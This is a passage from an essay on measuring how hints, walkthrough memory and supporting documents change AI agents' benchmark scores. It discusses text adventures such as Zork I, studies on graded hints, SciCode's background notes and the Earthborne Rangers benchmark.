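Suppose three agents that reason equally well are standing on the dam in *Zork I*. The puzzle's solution is to fetch the wrench, push the yellow button and turn the bolt. Each agent gets only the booklet's first-tier hint, "You can turn the bolt". The success rates are invented.

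| What the agent remembers | Without the hint | With the hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the dam | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| The solution, but only when something brings it to mind | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| The solution, unaided | 85% | 87% | 2 points |

The first agent has to work out the rest of the puzzle. The second needs only the word "bolt" to recall the wrench and the yellow button, neither of which the hint mentions. Its 60-point gain looks like excellent reasoning from the booklet but comes mostly from memory. The third agent seems bad at using hints, but it didn't need this one.

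Contamination can therefore raise or lower the hint gain, and a 25-game average could easily mix both effects. Measuring the hint in bits does not help, because a rise from 20% to 80% counts as two bits whether it comes from reasoning or from memory.

In the 2025 results, none of the 22 models finished a game without the booklets, so none successfully recited a complete walkthrough. They may still have had many partial memories like the second agent's.

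### What the newest models know

Early chatbots remembered little of use. Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* that ChatGPT could describe *Zork I* but invented scenes when asked for the walkthrough, including a brass lantern in the mailbox.

Cui and colleagues found that early in *Zork I*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a grue, a monster that lives in the dark, in its written reasoning before one had appeared in the game's text. They strongly suspect contamination, and they are probably right, but grues are famous well beyond the game, so a model can know about them without knowing how to solve any of the puzzles.

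GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary contains more direct evidence, a statement that it knew the *Zork I* walkthrough. Cui and colleagues ran this model and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 54 human-written games in TALES, which come from the Jericho collection. Each model played each game five times for 500 steps, with maximum reasoning effort. The agents could not save, restore or undo, and the prompt did not give the step limit.

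GPT-6 Astra earned 24.9% of the available points in the first 100 steps and 66.9% in 500. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 20.0% and 57.0%. Typing in a walkthrough earns 58.2% and 95.8%.

If the models were mainly reciting walkthroughs, they should do best on the games with the most documentation. Seventeen of the 54 games are Infocom games, which have both official hints and decades of fan solutions. The table separates the Infocom games from other games of similar length, using figures calculated from the scores for each game.

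| Games | Number | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough finishes within 100 steps | 20 | 98.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Longer, by Infocom | 17 | 50.9% | 41.0% | 98.7% |
| Longer, by others | 17 | 46.4% | 44.2% | 87.8% |

Scores depend far more on a game's length than on its publisher. GPT-6 Astra earned about half of the walkthrough's score on longer games, both Infocom's and the others. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on Infocom's games than on the others. This is only a rough test, because the other group includes *Adventure* and other famous games, and Infocom's puzzles may be harder. Still, it shows no sign that the official booklets and fan solutions gave the models a large advantage on Infocom's games as a whole.

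The advantage may be large for particular games. In *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in all five runs. In *Spellbreaker*, both averaged only 11.7%, although solutions have been online for decades and a walkthrough reaches the full score within 500 steps. The much weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet had averaged the same score in only 100 steps, so all three models may have been stuck at the same obstacle. The cause may be missing printed material, since agents in TALES get a short prompt without the feelies, and *Spellbreaker* asks a question whose answer is on the cards in the box.

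A model can also score higher than the supplied walkthrough. In *Lost Pig*, GPT-6 Astra earned all the points in every run, while the walkthrough in TALES earns 85.7% of them. The model was therefore not just following that walkthrough, though it may have known a better one.

### Getting back on track

Cui and colleagues think that GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models less in what it knows than in how well it can resume a remembered plan after a setback. Some older runs fit this view. When Cui and colleagues gave o3 1,000 steps in *Zork I*, it earned only 20.9% of the points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that mentioned the grue, earned 16.9% without extended thinking and 15.3% with it. Following the walkthrough earns 29.1% of the points in the first 100 steps. Solutions to *Zork I* were online long before anyone trained these models, so newly available solutions are unlikely to explain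 why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do so much better.

However, newer models may also remember more of the same text. Cui and colleagues did not measure how much of a walkthrough each model could recite, so they can't separate better recall from better recovery. The walkthrough condition from the previous section would help because it gives every model the same commands.

Better recovery also leaves much unexplained. In 21 of the 54 games, a walkthrough reaches the maximum score within 500 steps, but GPT-6 Astra never did in five runs. Those games account for 76% of the gap between its scores and the walkthrough's. Either the model doesn't know enough of their solutions or it can't carry them out, and the scores don't show which.

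### Poor play in a famous game

A study from February 2026 shows how little a well-known solution could help only a few months earlier. Gerrits had six chatbot configurations play *Zork I* for up to 500 moves. Three were versions of Claude, two were settings of ChatGPT 5.2, and one was Gemini 3. Each played five times with a brief prompt and five times with a detailed one. (That would make 60 runs, but Gerrits gives the total as 40.)

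The brief prompt contained little more than the game's name, *Zork*, and an instruction for the chatbot to answer with commands. The detailed prompt drew on the original manual. It explained movement, combat and the goal of collecting treasures, warned about a thief, and suggested opening the mailbox first. It did not contain solutions to the main puzzles.

The chatbots earned less than 10% of the points on average. The best result, by Claude Opus 4.5, was about 75 points out of 350. Neither the detailed prompt nor extended thinking made a visible difference, although five runs per combination could easily miss a small effect.

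Gerrits could not rule out contamination but took the low scores as a sign that there was little or none. This inference is weak because a model can know a solution and still fail to carry it out. In one run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through the maze and later entered a dark area without a light. In another, it left its treasures behind to climb a chimney, reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it, and went back down through a trap door that shut behind it. Knowing which treasures to collect would not have prevented either mistake.

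The study also ended a run when the player died, with no chance to recover. It recorded the final score, which can fall during a game, while TALES uses the highest score reached. These differences explain some of the gap between 75 points in February and the full 350 that Claude Opus 5.5 earned later in the year, but surely not most of it.

### Asking a model what it knows

An experimenter could also ask the model about the game directly. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser games that an agent plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, includes a small test of this kind. It asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten questions about specific situations in five of the games, and people graded the answers against walkthroughs.

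GPT-4o gave three partly correct answers and no fully correct ones, while Claude got nothing right. *FlashAdventure* concludes that GPT-4o was contaminated to some extent and Claude was not.

Two of GPT-4o's three answers are poor evidence of memory, because a model could guess much of them. One question was about a tent's colour, whether the player can enter it and what is inside. Another was about what a character gains by going to work, and the expected answer includes money. The third answer is more convincing because it correctly included a boy on Main Street in a detective game and a newspaper that the player can get there, although the way to get the newspaper was made up.

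Whatever GPT-4o knew did not make it a better player than Claude. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o completed 4.6% of the games' milestones and Claude completed 6.6%. *FlashAdventure* describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, but its clearest example is a single question on which GPT-4o showed some knowledge that it then did not act on.

A model can also act correctly during play even if it couldn't answer the question beforehand. Claude met seven of the ten situations during play and did the right thing in four. It may have worked out what to do from the screen, or the screen may have triggered a memory that the question had not. A wrong answer before play therefore doesn't prove that the model has no useful memory of the game.

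Questions with arbitrary answers make better recall tests. *FlashAdventure* asked two models for a four-digit padlock code, which a model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing, and neither knew it. For a text adventure, the experimenter could supply the first 20 commands of a walkthrough and ask the model for the next ten. Asking similar questions about an invented game would show how often the model guesses correctly. The test should be in a separate conversation so that the questions don't become hints during play.

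### Disguising an old game

An experimenter can make a model's memories less useful instead of asking what it remembers. The easiest way is to rename things in the game. A program between the agent and the game replaces words in the game's output and translates the agent's commands back. The hint booklet needs the same changes.

Suppose the booklet's first tier raises an agent's success rate at the dam from 20% to 80% in the original game, but only from 10% to 30% in a renamed copy. The gain falls from 60 percentage points to 20, which suggests that about two thirds of the gain in the original depended on the agent recognising the game.

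This calculation assumes that the new names leave the puzzle equally difficult. If the wrench becomes a "florp", the agent can't use its knowledge that wrenches turn bolts, so a fall in its score no longer shows that it was relying on memory. If the new names still suggest what the objects do, the agent may recognise the game anyway. It could probably do so from a white house with a boarded front door and a mailbox, whatever the objects inside are called.

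Changing the map would make a different part of the remembered walkthrough wrong. The same kind of program could swap north and south throughout *Zork I*, in both the descriptions and the commands. The puzzles and distances would stay the same, but an agent that types *north*, *north* from memory to go from the dam to the Maintenance Room would go the wrong way. A strong model might notice the swap and reverse its remembered directions. Rearranging the rooms would be harder for the model to correct for, but the experimenter would have to edit the game itself and check that it can still be finished.

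In either version, the agent can use a remembered solution to a puzzle, because the bolt still needs a wrench even if the wrench has moved. Changing the map would therefore show whether the agent had memorised a route, but reveal little about whether it had memorised the puzzle solutions.

### Games nobody has published

Cui and colleagues recommend the most thorough remedy, which is to use newly written games that researchers keep private until the test. As a partial substitute, they had GPT-6 Astra play *Break-In*, a less well-documented game outside TALES, with its built-in hints turned off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the model connected a red hat with a cockerel's red comb. It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected the player's head and let the player in.

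This looks much more like solving the puzzle than recalling the answer, and a cryptic hint would require the same sort of indirect reasoning. Cui and colleagues say that recalling a walkthrough could not explain it. That is slightly too strong, because "less well-documented" does not mean undocumented, and a vague memory could have suggested the hat. The evidence also comes from only one puzzle in one run.

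Another small example is a private ten-room game in which the player has to collect three keys. The hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a room two rooms away. The game's designer began testing models on it in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 was the first to finish it, in August. It took 76 turns, compared with 48 for perfect play. It tried several wrong theories about the crank and failed seven times to use a magnifying glass correctly, which a model that remembered the solution would have had no reason to do.

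The result shows that a current agent can solve a new text adventure without hints, but not how well it would do on a long one. The game has ten rooms, which is very small by Infocom's standards, and the report describes one successful run. The agent also used software that kept a map and made the agent write down and test hypotheses, and the designer had adjusted that software the night before. The software may have contributed as much to the success as the model did.

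Cui and colleagues point out that an obscure game enters the next training set once someone publishes records of play. The designer of the ten-room game has already described its main puzzles and their solutions online. TALES adds to the problem for older games, since its public release includes the commands from the 500-step runs. In five of those runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in *Zork I*, so the release contains five new walkthroughs of that game.

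Keeping a game private also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. Cui and colleagues suggest a steady supply of new games, with one model writing them, another playing them and a person in between. This could produce games faster than they leak, but the first model may write puzzles that resemble those in its training data, and a similar model may then find them easy. The person would have to watch for familiar puzzles as well as broken ones.

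A new game has no InvisiClues booklet, so someone has to write the hints too. This makes scores difficult to compare with those from TextQuests, but it lets the experimenter control how much the hints reveal, which Infocom's booklets do not allow. For the same puzzle, one booklet can give only a cryptic hint and another can state the action. Because both booklets are new, the model has no older copy to remember.

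## How scores change with the amount and timing of help

An experimenter who writes a new booklet can also release the hints one at a time when the agent gets stuck, which is closer to how people used the InvisiClues. TextQuests instead supplies every hint at the start and measures how far an agent gets with that fixed amount of help. Releasing hints gradually can also measure how much help the agent needed.

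### Scoring a learner by the help needed

In the 1980s, the psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed gradual release for testing children and called it graduated prompting. The child works on a reasoning puzzle, such as continuing a series of letters. When the child gets stuck, the tester gives a general hint, then more specific ones, until the child solves the puzzle or has seen the whole solution. The score is the number of hints given. The child then gets new puzzles that use the same rules in a different form, and the tester counts hints again. Campione and Brown found that these counts helped predict how much a child would later learn, beyond what an IQ score predicted.

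An ordinary test gives the same mark to a child who needed one hint and a child who needed the full solution, since neither solved the puzzle alone. A benchmark without hints likewise gives the same score to every agent that fails a puzzle, however close each came.

Many computer tutors also give hints in steps, usually when the student presses a help button. The last hint typically states the answer so that the student can move on. Researchers have long known that many students click quickly through the early hints to reach it, so the number of hints a student opened is poor evidence of how many the student needed. Someone testing an agent can prevent this by controlling when each hint is released, which is harder to do in a classroom.

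### Hints for an agent that is stuck

*FlashAdventure*, the benchmark of browser games, includes a small test of releasing hints gradually. The researchers split walkthroughs into hints and grouped them by stage of the game. In a detective game about a murder in a tea shop, the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got the next hints only after 100 steps without reaching a milestone. It completed every milestone in 758 turns, whereas without hints it had reached one milestone in 1,000 turns.

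Most of these hints stated the action to take. One was to use a crab to cut a chain, which few players would think of. The result therefore shows that the agent could follow instructions in this game, but gives little evidence about whether it could reason from a vague clue. The agent also seems to have followed the instructions quickly. The hints came in six groups, so if it waited 100 turns for each group, it waited for 600 of its 758 turns.

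In the other game, an escape from a computer office, the agent received hints every 50 turns and still didn't reach the first milestone. One of the first hints was to look at the pattern of the books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer. The agent still had to see the pattern correctly and reproduce it, so more advice about where to look would not have helped much.

*FlashAdventure* compares hints with no hints, so it doesn't show whether the timing mattered. Testing that would require a third condition, with the same hints in the prompt from the start. The agent would then have to find the right hint for each stage, but it could also plan ahead and would have no reason to wait for hints. When hints are released by stage, the agent also learns which part of the game comes next, just as it would if it were shown only the relevant entry.

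EscapeBench, a set of text-based escape-room games, gives an agent help when it stops making progress and reports the number of hints as a result. This is close to Campione and Brown's method. In Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security challenges, an experimenter can give the agent a challenge whole or divide it into subtasks, each with a question to answer on the way to the solution. The subtasks allow partial credit, but they also reveal part of the route, much as the printed questions in an InvisiClues booklet reveal which puzzles exist.

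Deciding when an agent is stuck is hard because an agent in an unfamiliar game has to spend some steps exploring, and these steps produce no more progress than aimless wandering does. Cui and colleagues built programs to detect two other kinds of failure in TALES but not aimless wandering, because telling it from useful exploration would require knowing what the agent already knew.

Any fixed waiting time is therefore a compromise, because a short wait gives hints to agents that were about to solve the puzzle, while a long one leaves little time to use the hints. If TextQuests released one hint after every 100 steps without progress, an agent could get at most four useful hints in a 500-step run, since a fifth would arrive as the run ended. Some hints would also come after the agent had destroyed the object it needed, although in TextQuests the agent could restore an earlier position.

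### What a list of commands is worth

Letting the agent ask for help avoids the waiting time, but the agent may not ask. The standard prompt in TALES advises the agent to try the command *help* when it is stuck. In the cooking games, this command lists the forms that other commands can take. Qwen3-8B scored 18% without that list in the prompt and 32% with it. The model could have got the same list by entering *help*, so it probably asked too rarely or too late. Other differences between the prompts may also have contributed.

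The largest gain came from a prompt that listed the commands that would work at each step. This raised the score to 39%, more than double the original, without any hints about how to cook the meal. The list still helps with the task itself, because the agent can choose from a few commands instead of having to think of one.

Cui and colleagues call the list of working commands *privileged information*, meaning knowledge the agent cannot get within the game. They use *domain information* for what the agent could discover by exploring, such as the rule that meals can only be cooked in the kitchen. They object to putting either in the prompt of a test of basic ability, because finding things out is one of the skills needed to play text adventures.

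The two categories of help affect success differently. When Cui and colleagues trained models with the list of working commands, success rose a lot in two collections of games, showed no similar gain in a third and fell in a fourth. Training with the text from the *help* command improved success in every collection except the one where the command only repeats the goal.

But the distinction concerns where information comes from, not how much of the solution it gives away. By these definitions, most of an InvisiClues booklet is domain information, because a player could in principle discover that the bolt needs a wrench or that the poodle likes bones. Most of a complete walkthrough would also be domain information.

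People who use agents give them all the help they can, so it is reasonable to object that a test without any is artificial. Cui and colleagues largely accept this. They say they want scaffolds, the prompts, memory and other support that experimenters add around a model, to be documented more than restricted. A minimal version of the test then serves as a baseline, and the gain over it shows what the support contributed. TextQuests meets this standard in its own results by publishing both scores.

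### Turning up the help gradually

Cui and colleagues also warn that extra information can hide differences between models by making a task so easy that weak models score almost as well as strong ones. The most thorough study of graded help found that hints can instead reveal these differences.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well a large model would do on a hard test before it was trained. Developers usually train a series of small models and extend the trend in their scores, but there is no trend to extend if all the small models score close to zero. The researchers therefore made each test gradually easier until even the small models got some answers right.

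They began with a correct worked solution to each problem and removed the final answer. They then showed the model part of the solution, using a hint level *H* that ran from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) in steps of 0.1:

- With *truncation*, the model sees the opening part of the solution. At *H* = 0.3, it sees the first 30%.
- With *masking*, the model sees the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. At *H* = 0.3, it sees 30% of the words, scattered throughout.

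For two of the three tests, a language model rewrote the solutions to stop just before the last step. A search found the answer's text in 177 of the 2,360 rewritten solutions. Only six of these stated the answer, and the rest contained its text by coincidence, for example as a number in the problem.

The researchers then fitted one formula to the scores of all the models in a series at every hint level:

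$$\text{accuracy} = \max\bigl(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *C* is the size of the model, measured as the logarithm of its parameter count or of the computation used to train it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *A* and *L* are the highest and lowest accuracies the curve approaches, and *F* is a floor for models too weak to do better than occasional luck. The fit determines *A*, *L*, *F* and the three β values.

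Suppose, as an invented example, that the floor is 0, the ceiling is 100%, β<sub>1</sub> is 1.5, β<sub>2</sub> is 6 and β<sub>3</sub> is −34. A model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> operations has *C* = 20 and scores 2% without hints. Showing it half of the solution raises its score to 27%, which is what a model trained with 100 times as much computation scores without hints. In this example, each additional quarter of the solution raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

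Real scores followed this pattern quite closely. With masking or truncation, the formula missed the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When it was fitted only to the smaller models and used to predict the largest model's accuracy without hints, its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the usual method. In one series, the largest model scored 12%. The usual method had predicted nearly 100%, while the prediction from hinted scores was off by 3 points.

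Scores climbed steadily as more words appeared in a masked solution, but with a truncated solution they hardly moved until the model had seen most of it. Showing half the solution therefore helped more with masking than with truncation.

Weak models also got little from even the most generous hints. Models in the Delphi series trained with less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations scored at most 12% on school word problems, even after reading the whole solution except the final answer. Claude Haiku 3.5's tiny gain in TextQuests could have a similar cause.

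### Why hints can widen or narrow the gap between models

The S-shaped curve explains how both Cui and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues can be right. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The following figures come from the same curve, for two invented models that differ slightly in ability:

| Amount of help | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
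| Moderate | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| A lot | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

Moderate help makes small differences in ability easy to see, and too much help hides them again. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on sets of seven models whose unaided scores were nearly the same. On the AIME competition problems, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints. The ranking was most accurate when the models saw 70% of the solution and much less accurate when they saw all of it. But on a set of very hard expert questions, the ranking kept getting more accurate up to the full solution, so the best amount of help has to be found by trial.

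Some kinds of help reveal nothing new about a model. As a check, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a procedure that simply replaces the model's answer with the correct one with probability *H*. If *a* is the model's accuracy without hints, the result is:

$$\text{accuracy with help} = H + (1 - H)\,a$$

At *H* = 0.5, a model that scores 0% without hints rises to 50%, and one that scores 20% rises to 60%. Anyone who knows the unhinted scores can calculate the hinted ones without running the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that if the hinted score depends only on the unhinted score, in the same way for every model, it can't improve a prediction that already uses the unhinted score.

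A game would be a test of this kind if its booklet gave every agent the answers and every agent could use them equally well. TextQuests is clearly not such a test, because Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same without booklets but very differently with them. The booklets revealed a real difference between those models.

All of these results come from single questions, and an agent's run can go wrong in many more ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for an agent could replay the opening part of a successful run and leave the agent to finish. A walkthrough would make this easy in a text adventure. But a score with a replay would measure something different from a score with a booklet, because the replay carries out the early steps as well as revealing them.

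### Help that lowers the score

Average scores can change smoothly even when results on individual problems are erratic. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used hints to find out how much reasoning a problem needs. They took the long written reasoning of one model, divided it at phrases such as "let me verify", and gave the opening pieces to a similar model that normally answers briefly. They looked for the smallest number of pieces that led to a correct answer, a measure very much like Campione and Brown's score.

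Between 36% and 50% of the competition problems needed no hint. But for 68% to 75% of the problems, a model that succeeded with some number of pieces could fail when given more. Fan and colleagues think the extra pieces can distract the model. This is plausible because reasoning that includes self-checks often contains false starts, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues used clean solutions.

Chance could also produce many of these reversals. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at every hint level would get through 25 levels without a failure only 7% of the time. It would therefore fail at some levels on most problems, even if no hint ever distracted it. Distinguishing chance from distraction would require repeated attempts at each level.

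Better evidence of harm comes from a benchmark of office tasks, in which agents use tools to search files and databases. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, studied how models failed at one database task and rewrote the task to prevent the most common mistakes. The new version told the agent to look up the structure of the database first, and gave one column a clearer name. The average score rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30, and one small model's score rose from 1 to 26. The agent still had to calculate the answer.

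The same changes, plus a note that zero could be a correct result, did much less for a harder task that asked for six facts instead of one. The average rose only from 5.8 to 7.3, and the best model got worse. In one set of 240 attempts, its success rate fell from 71.7% to 56.2%, and in another from 67.9% to 58.8%. The larger drop is too big to be chance. (A compressed version of the model fell by only 4 points, which could be.)

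Roig traced the decline to two changes in the model's behaviour. Without hints, the model usually copied values such as "active" directly from the instructions. With hints, it more often wrote "Active", apparently because it now treated the database as following a common naming style, and the search failed. The model also stopped looking at samples of the data to check its assumptions. It had done this in only 15 of 480 attempts without hints, so this change can explain at most 3 points of the decline. Most of the decline must have another cause, probably the capitalization.

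Irrelevant hints can also lower scores. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Give me a hint*, tested 11 older models on mathematics problems. Correct hints raised the average score from 53.6% to 56.2%, while hints for a different problem lowered it to 46.3%, about the same as deliberately misleading hints. Irrelevant hints therefore lowered scores more than correct ones raised them. Nearly every line in an InvisiClues booklet is irrelevant at any given moment, but each appears under a question about a particular puzzle, which should make it much easier to ignore. Current models are probably also harder to mislead.

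### Reading the whole curve

Since too little and too much help can both make a test uninformative, the right amount depends on the model. A method for training models makes use of this. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a type of training in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is:

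$$1 - (1 - p)^G - p^G$$

The chance that eight attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is about 8% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time, over 99% for one that succeeds half the time, and about 8% again for one that succeeds 99% of the time. For training that depends on this mix, a hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 99% is therefore no more useful than no hint. Liao and colleagues strengthen the hint only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and they test the trained model without hints. Across three models, their method raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.0 points over the same training without hints.

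An experimenter could likewise test an agent with several amounts of help and draw a curve. The next table gives invented progress scores for two agents:

| Hints in the prompt | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| The first tier of each entry | 45% | 27% |
| Every tier that doesn't state the action | 54% | 33% |
| The complete booklet | 60% | 60% |

In TextQuests, these agents would have identical results, 25% without the booklet and 60% with it. The curve shows that agent A can reason from a hint, since it gets 20 of its 35 extra points from the first nudges, while agent B gets 27 of its 35 only when the booklet states the action. The curve also shows the least help an agent needs to reach a certain level, a score similar to those used in graduated prompting. To reach 40%, agent A needs only the first nudges, while agent B needs the stated actions.

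However, the tiers are an uneven scale. The poodle question in *Wishbringer* has eight, while the green bubble question in *Zork I* has one. The first tier can be a nudge in one entry and the solution in another. Measuring each hint in bits would give a more regular scale, but it would take many more runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Wen, Ma and Liang that builds this measurement into the test. A model can question a guide that has the answer, and each reply counts against the model according to how many bits of information it contains, given what the model already predicted.

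## Manuals, background notes and issue reports in other evaluations

Infocom wrote its booklets so that players could take a little help at a time. Other evaluations often supply documents written for other purposes, such as a linguist's description of a language or a programmer's bug report. Their writers had no reason to give help gradually, so an evaluator has to find out afterwards how much of the answer each document contains.

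The table puts the common kinds of material in a rough order, starting with the furthest from the answer.

| Kind of material | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A board game's rulebook | Find a strategy and play it |
| Concepts | A note on how light pushes on a small particle | Work out how the concept applies |
| Worked examples | A sentence in a rare language with its translation | Find similar examples and adapt them |
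| Hints | A bug report that names the faulty function | Work out the correction |
| Solutions | A comment with the corrected code | Copy it |

Real documents usually belong in more than one row. A note on a concept may also derive the formula the agent is supposed to program, and a grammar book contains many translated sentences.

### Rules that leave out the strategy

Epoch AI uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game played mostly with cards, to measure whether agents learn from experience. An agent plays the first five days of the game's story many times and takes notes, and only its last playthroughs count. The agent has the rulebook, the map and a database of the cards, which explain how the game works but not how to play it well.

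Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs. All three scored far below an experienced human player, who reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

The agents' main weakness was managing fatigue, even though the rules in their context window explained how it works. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. Their days therefore lasted about 7.7 rounds, compared with 15 for the expert and 5.3 for random play.

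Epoch AI tested whether missing advice was the problem by giving the agents a guide with all the tactics and strategy that an experienced player could think of. The agents reached between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI calls modest, considering that the guide "essentially hands models the answer key". But that guide was mostly advice, which an agent still has to turn into moves. Epoch AI later wrote a guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, which had a larger effect.

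The July results are out of date. According to the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models have scored above the median human on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and have occasionally matched the best human. They have also begun to learn across playthroughs. Epoch AI measures this by comparing an agent's score after a run of ten playthroughs with its score in a separate run of only two, in which it has to do well immediately. The agent has the same rulebook, cards and map in both runs, so their effect should largely cancel out. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with the longer run in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two or three more.

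Part of GPT-6 Astra's initial jump came from a single card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had the same card database, which contained something close to a solution, and had even played the card, but none had worked out how powerful it could be. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate, and the best human participant used it too. But Epoch AI banned the card and deleted it from the reference material because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick.

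NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and every attempt takes place in a different dungeon. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, the blogger Kenny (2026) describes the first recorded win by a language model agent, on 21 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, using software it had written for itself. During the run, it could consult reference material, including the game's source code, which describes the rules much more completely than a rulebook does.

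The source code specifies what every monster and object can do, but it contains no walkthrough, and a fixed list of commands would be useless in a new dungeon. It can also enable strategies that a rulebook would not. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that in 2019 a conventional program won at record speed by predicting the game's random numbers, which takes detailed knowledge of how the game generates them.

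The NetHack and first *Earthborne Rangers* tests differ in too many ways to show whether the source code made the difference in results. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model than the ones Epoch AI tested in July. NetHack is also famous, and its source code has been public for decades, so the model had very probably seen a lot of it in training. Earlier models had probably seen it too, and they struggled when Kenny tested them in January. Measuring what the code contributed would take repeated runs with and without it. Ryan and colleagues add that the AI wins so far relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They have an interest in the comparison because they work for a company whose own system wins far more often, but three attempts, one of them a win, are too few to estimate a success rate.

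### Scientists' notes in SciCode

SciCode tests models on writing code for research problems in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and mathematics. Scientists based its 80 problems mainly on scripts from their own work and divided the problems into 338 steps, each requiring one function. They also wrote background notes, which an evaluator can include or leave out.

According to *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark tests scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding when models don't receive the background notes. Adding the notes shifts the focus to coding and following instructions, because they provide both the knowledge and the "reasoning steps". The paper uses the version without notes as its standard. In 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved three of the 65 test problems (4.6%) without notes and eight (12.3%) with them.

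The amount of help in the notes depends partly on how weak models were at the time. Tian and colleagues found most of the problems too hard for even the best models, so they often simplified them and added background during revision. A note therefore contains what a scientist thought would make the problem manageable for models in 2024, which may be more than a scientist would normally look up.

Current models do much better, but SciCode hid this for a while because many of its tests were wrong. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found 263 defects, of which 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions. Correcting them raised GPT-5.5's score on individual steps from 55.7% to 95.1%, with notes in both cases. Removing the notes from the corrected version had a smaller effect, though still a substantial one:

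| Model | Steps, no notes | Steps, with notes | Whole problems, no notes | Whole problems, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | 65.6% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | 51.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | 57.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | 46.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 68.8% |

The notes affect results on whole problems more than on individual steps, because a single failed step means the whole problem is failed. They may also change the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six more problems than Claude Opus 4.8 with notes and four fewer without them, but each model was run only once per condition, and differences this small could be due to chance.

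Hu and colleagues then examined what the notes had supplied, which TextQuests does not do. They looked at 31 steps that at least two of the three strongest models failed without the notes and passed with them, and found four recurring causes. These causes fall at quite different places in the order from rules to solutions.

Some notes supplied a fact, such as that a photon bouncing straight back off a material transfers twice its original momentum. The models had used the original value. Even with the note, a model still has to write the program.

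Other notes supplied most of the reasoning. One problem concerns tiny particles that light holds in a row, and its note derives the equations step by step, from the forces between the particles to the final formula. Without the note, all three models got the formula wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 omitted a shift in frequency. With the note, a model mainly has to turn equations into code, so the note is close to a solution if the problem is meant to test physics, but only a starting point if it is meant to test programming.

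The remaining two causes have little to do with missing knowledge. One problem specified an unusual version of a standard numerical method, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The note repeated equations already in the problem, and the models then used them. In another problem, the models had the right method but made slips such as halving a half-step twice, and the note worked as a check.

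Hu and colleagues describe the failures as knowledge gaps, partly because the weaker DeepSeek models lost more without the notes. This is not very good evidence, because weaker models would also be more likely to ignore an instruction or make a slip. Their own examples suggest that part of the gain came from repeating information the models already had. An experimenter could test this by replacing the note with a second copy of the problem statement. If the score rose about as much, the model had needed a reminder rather than new information.

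SciCode can also supply correct code for the earlier steps of a problem as worked examples. In 2024, models generally did better on a step when they had more of these solutions, up to nine. Part of this pattern may come from differences between the problems, since half have three steps or fewer and only the long ones contribute to comparisons at later steps.

### Translated sentences in a grammar book

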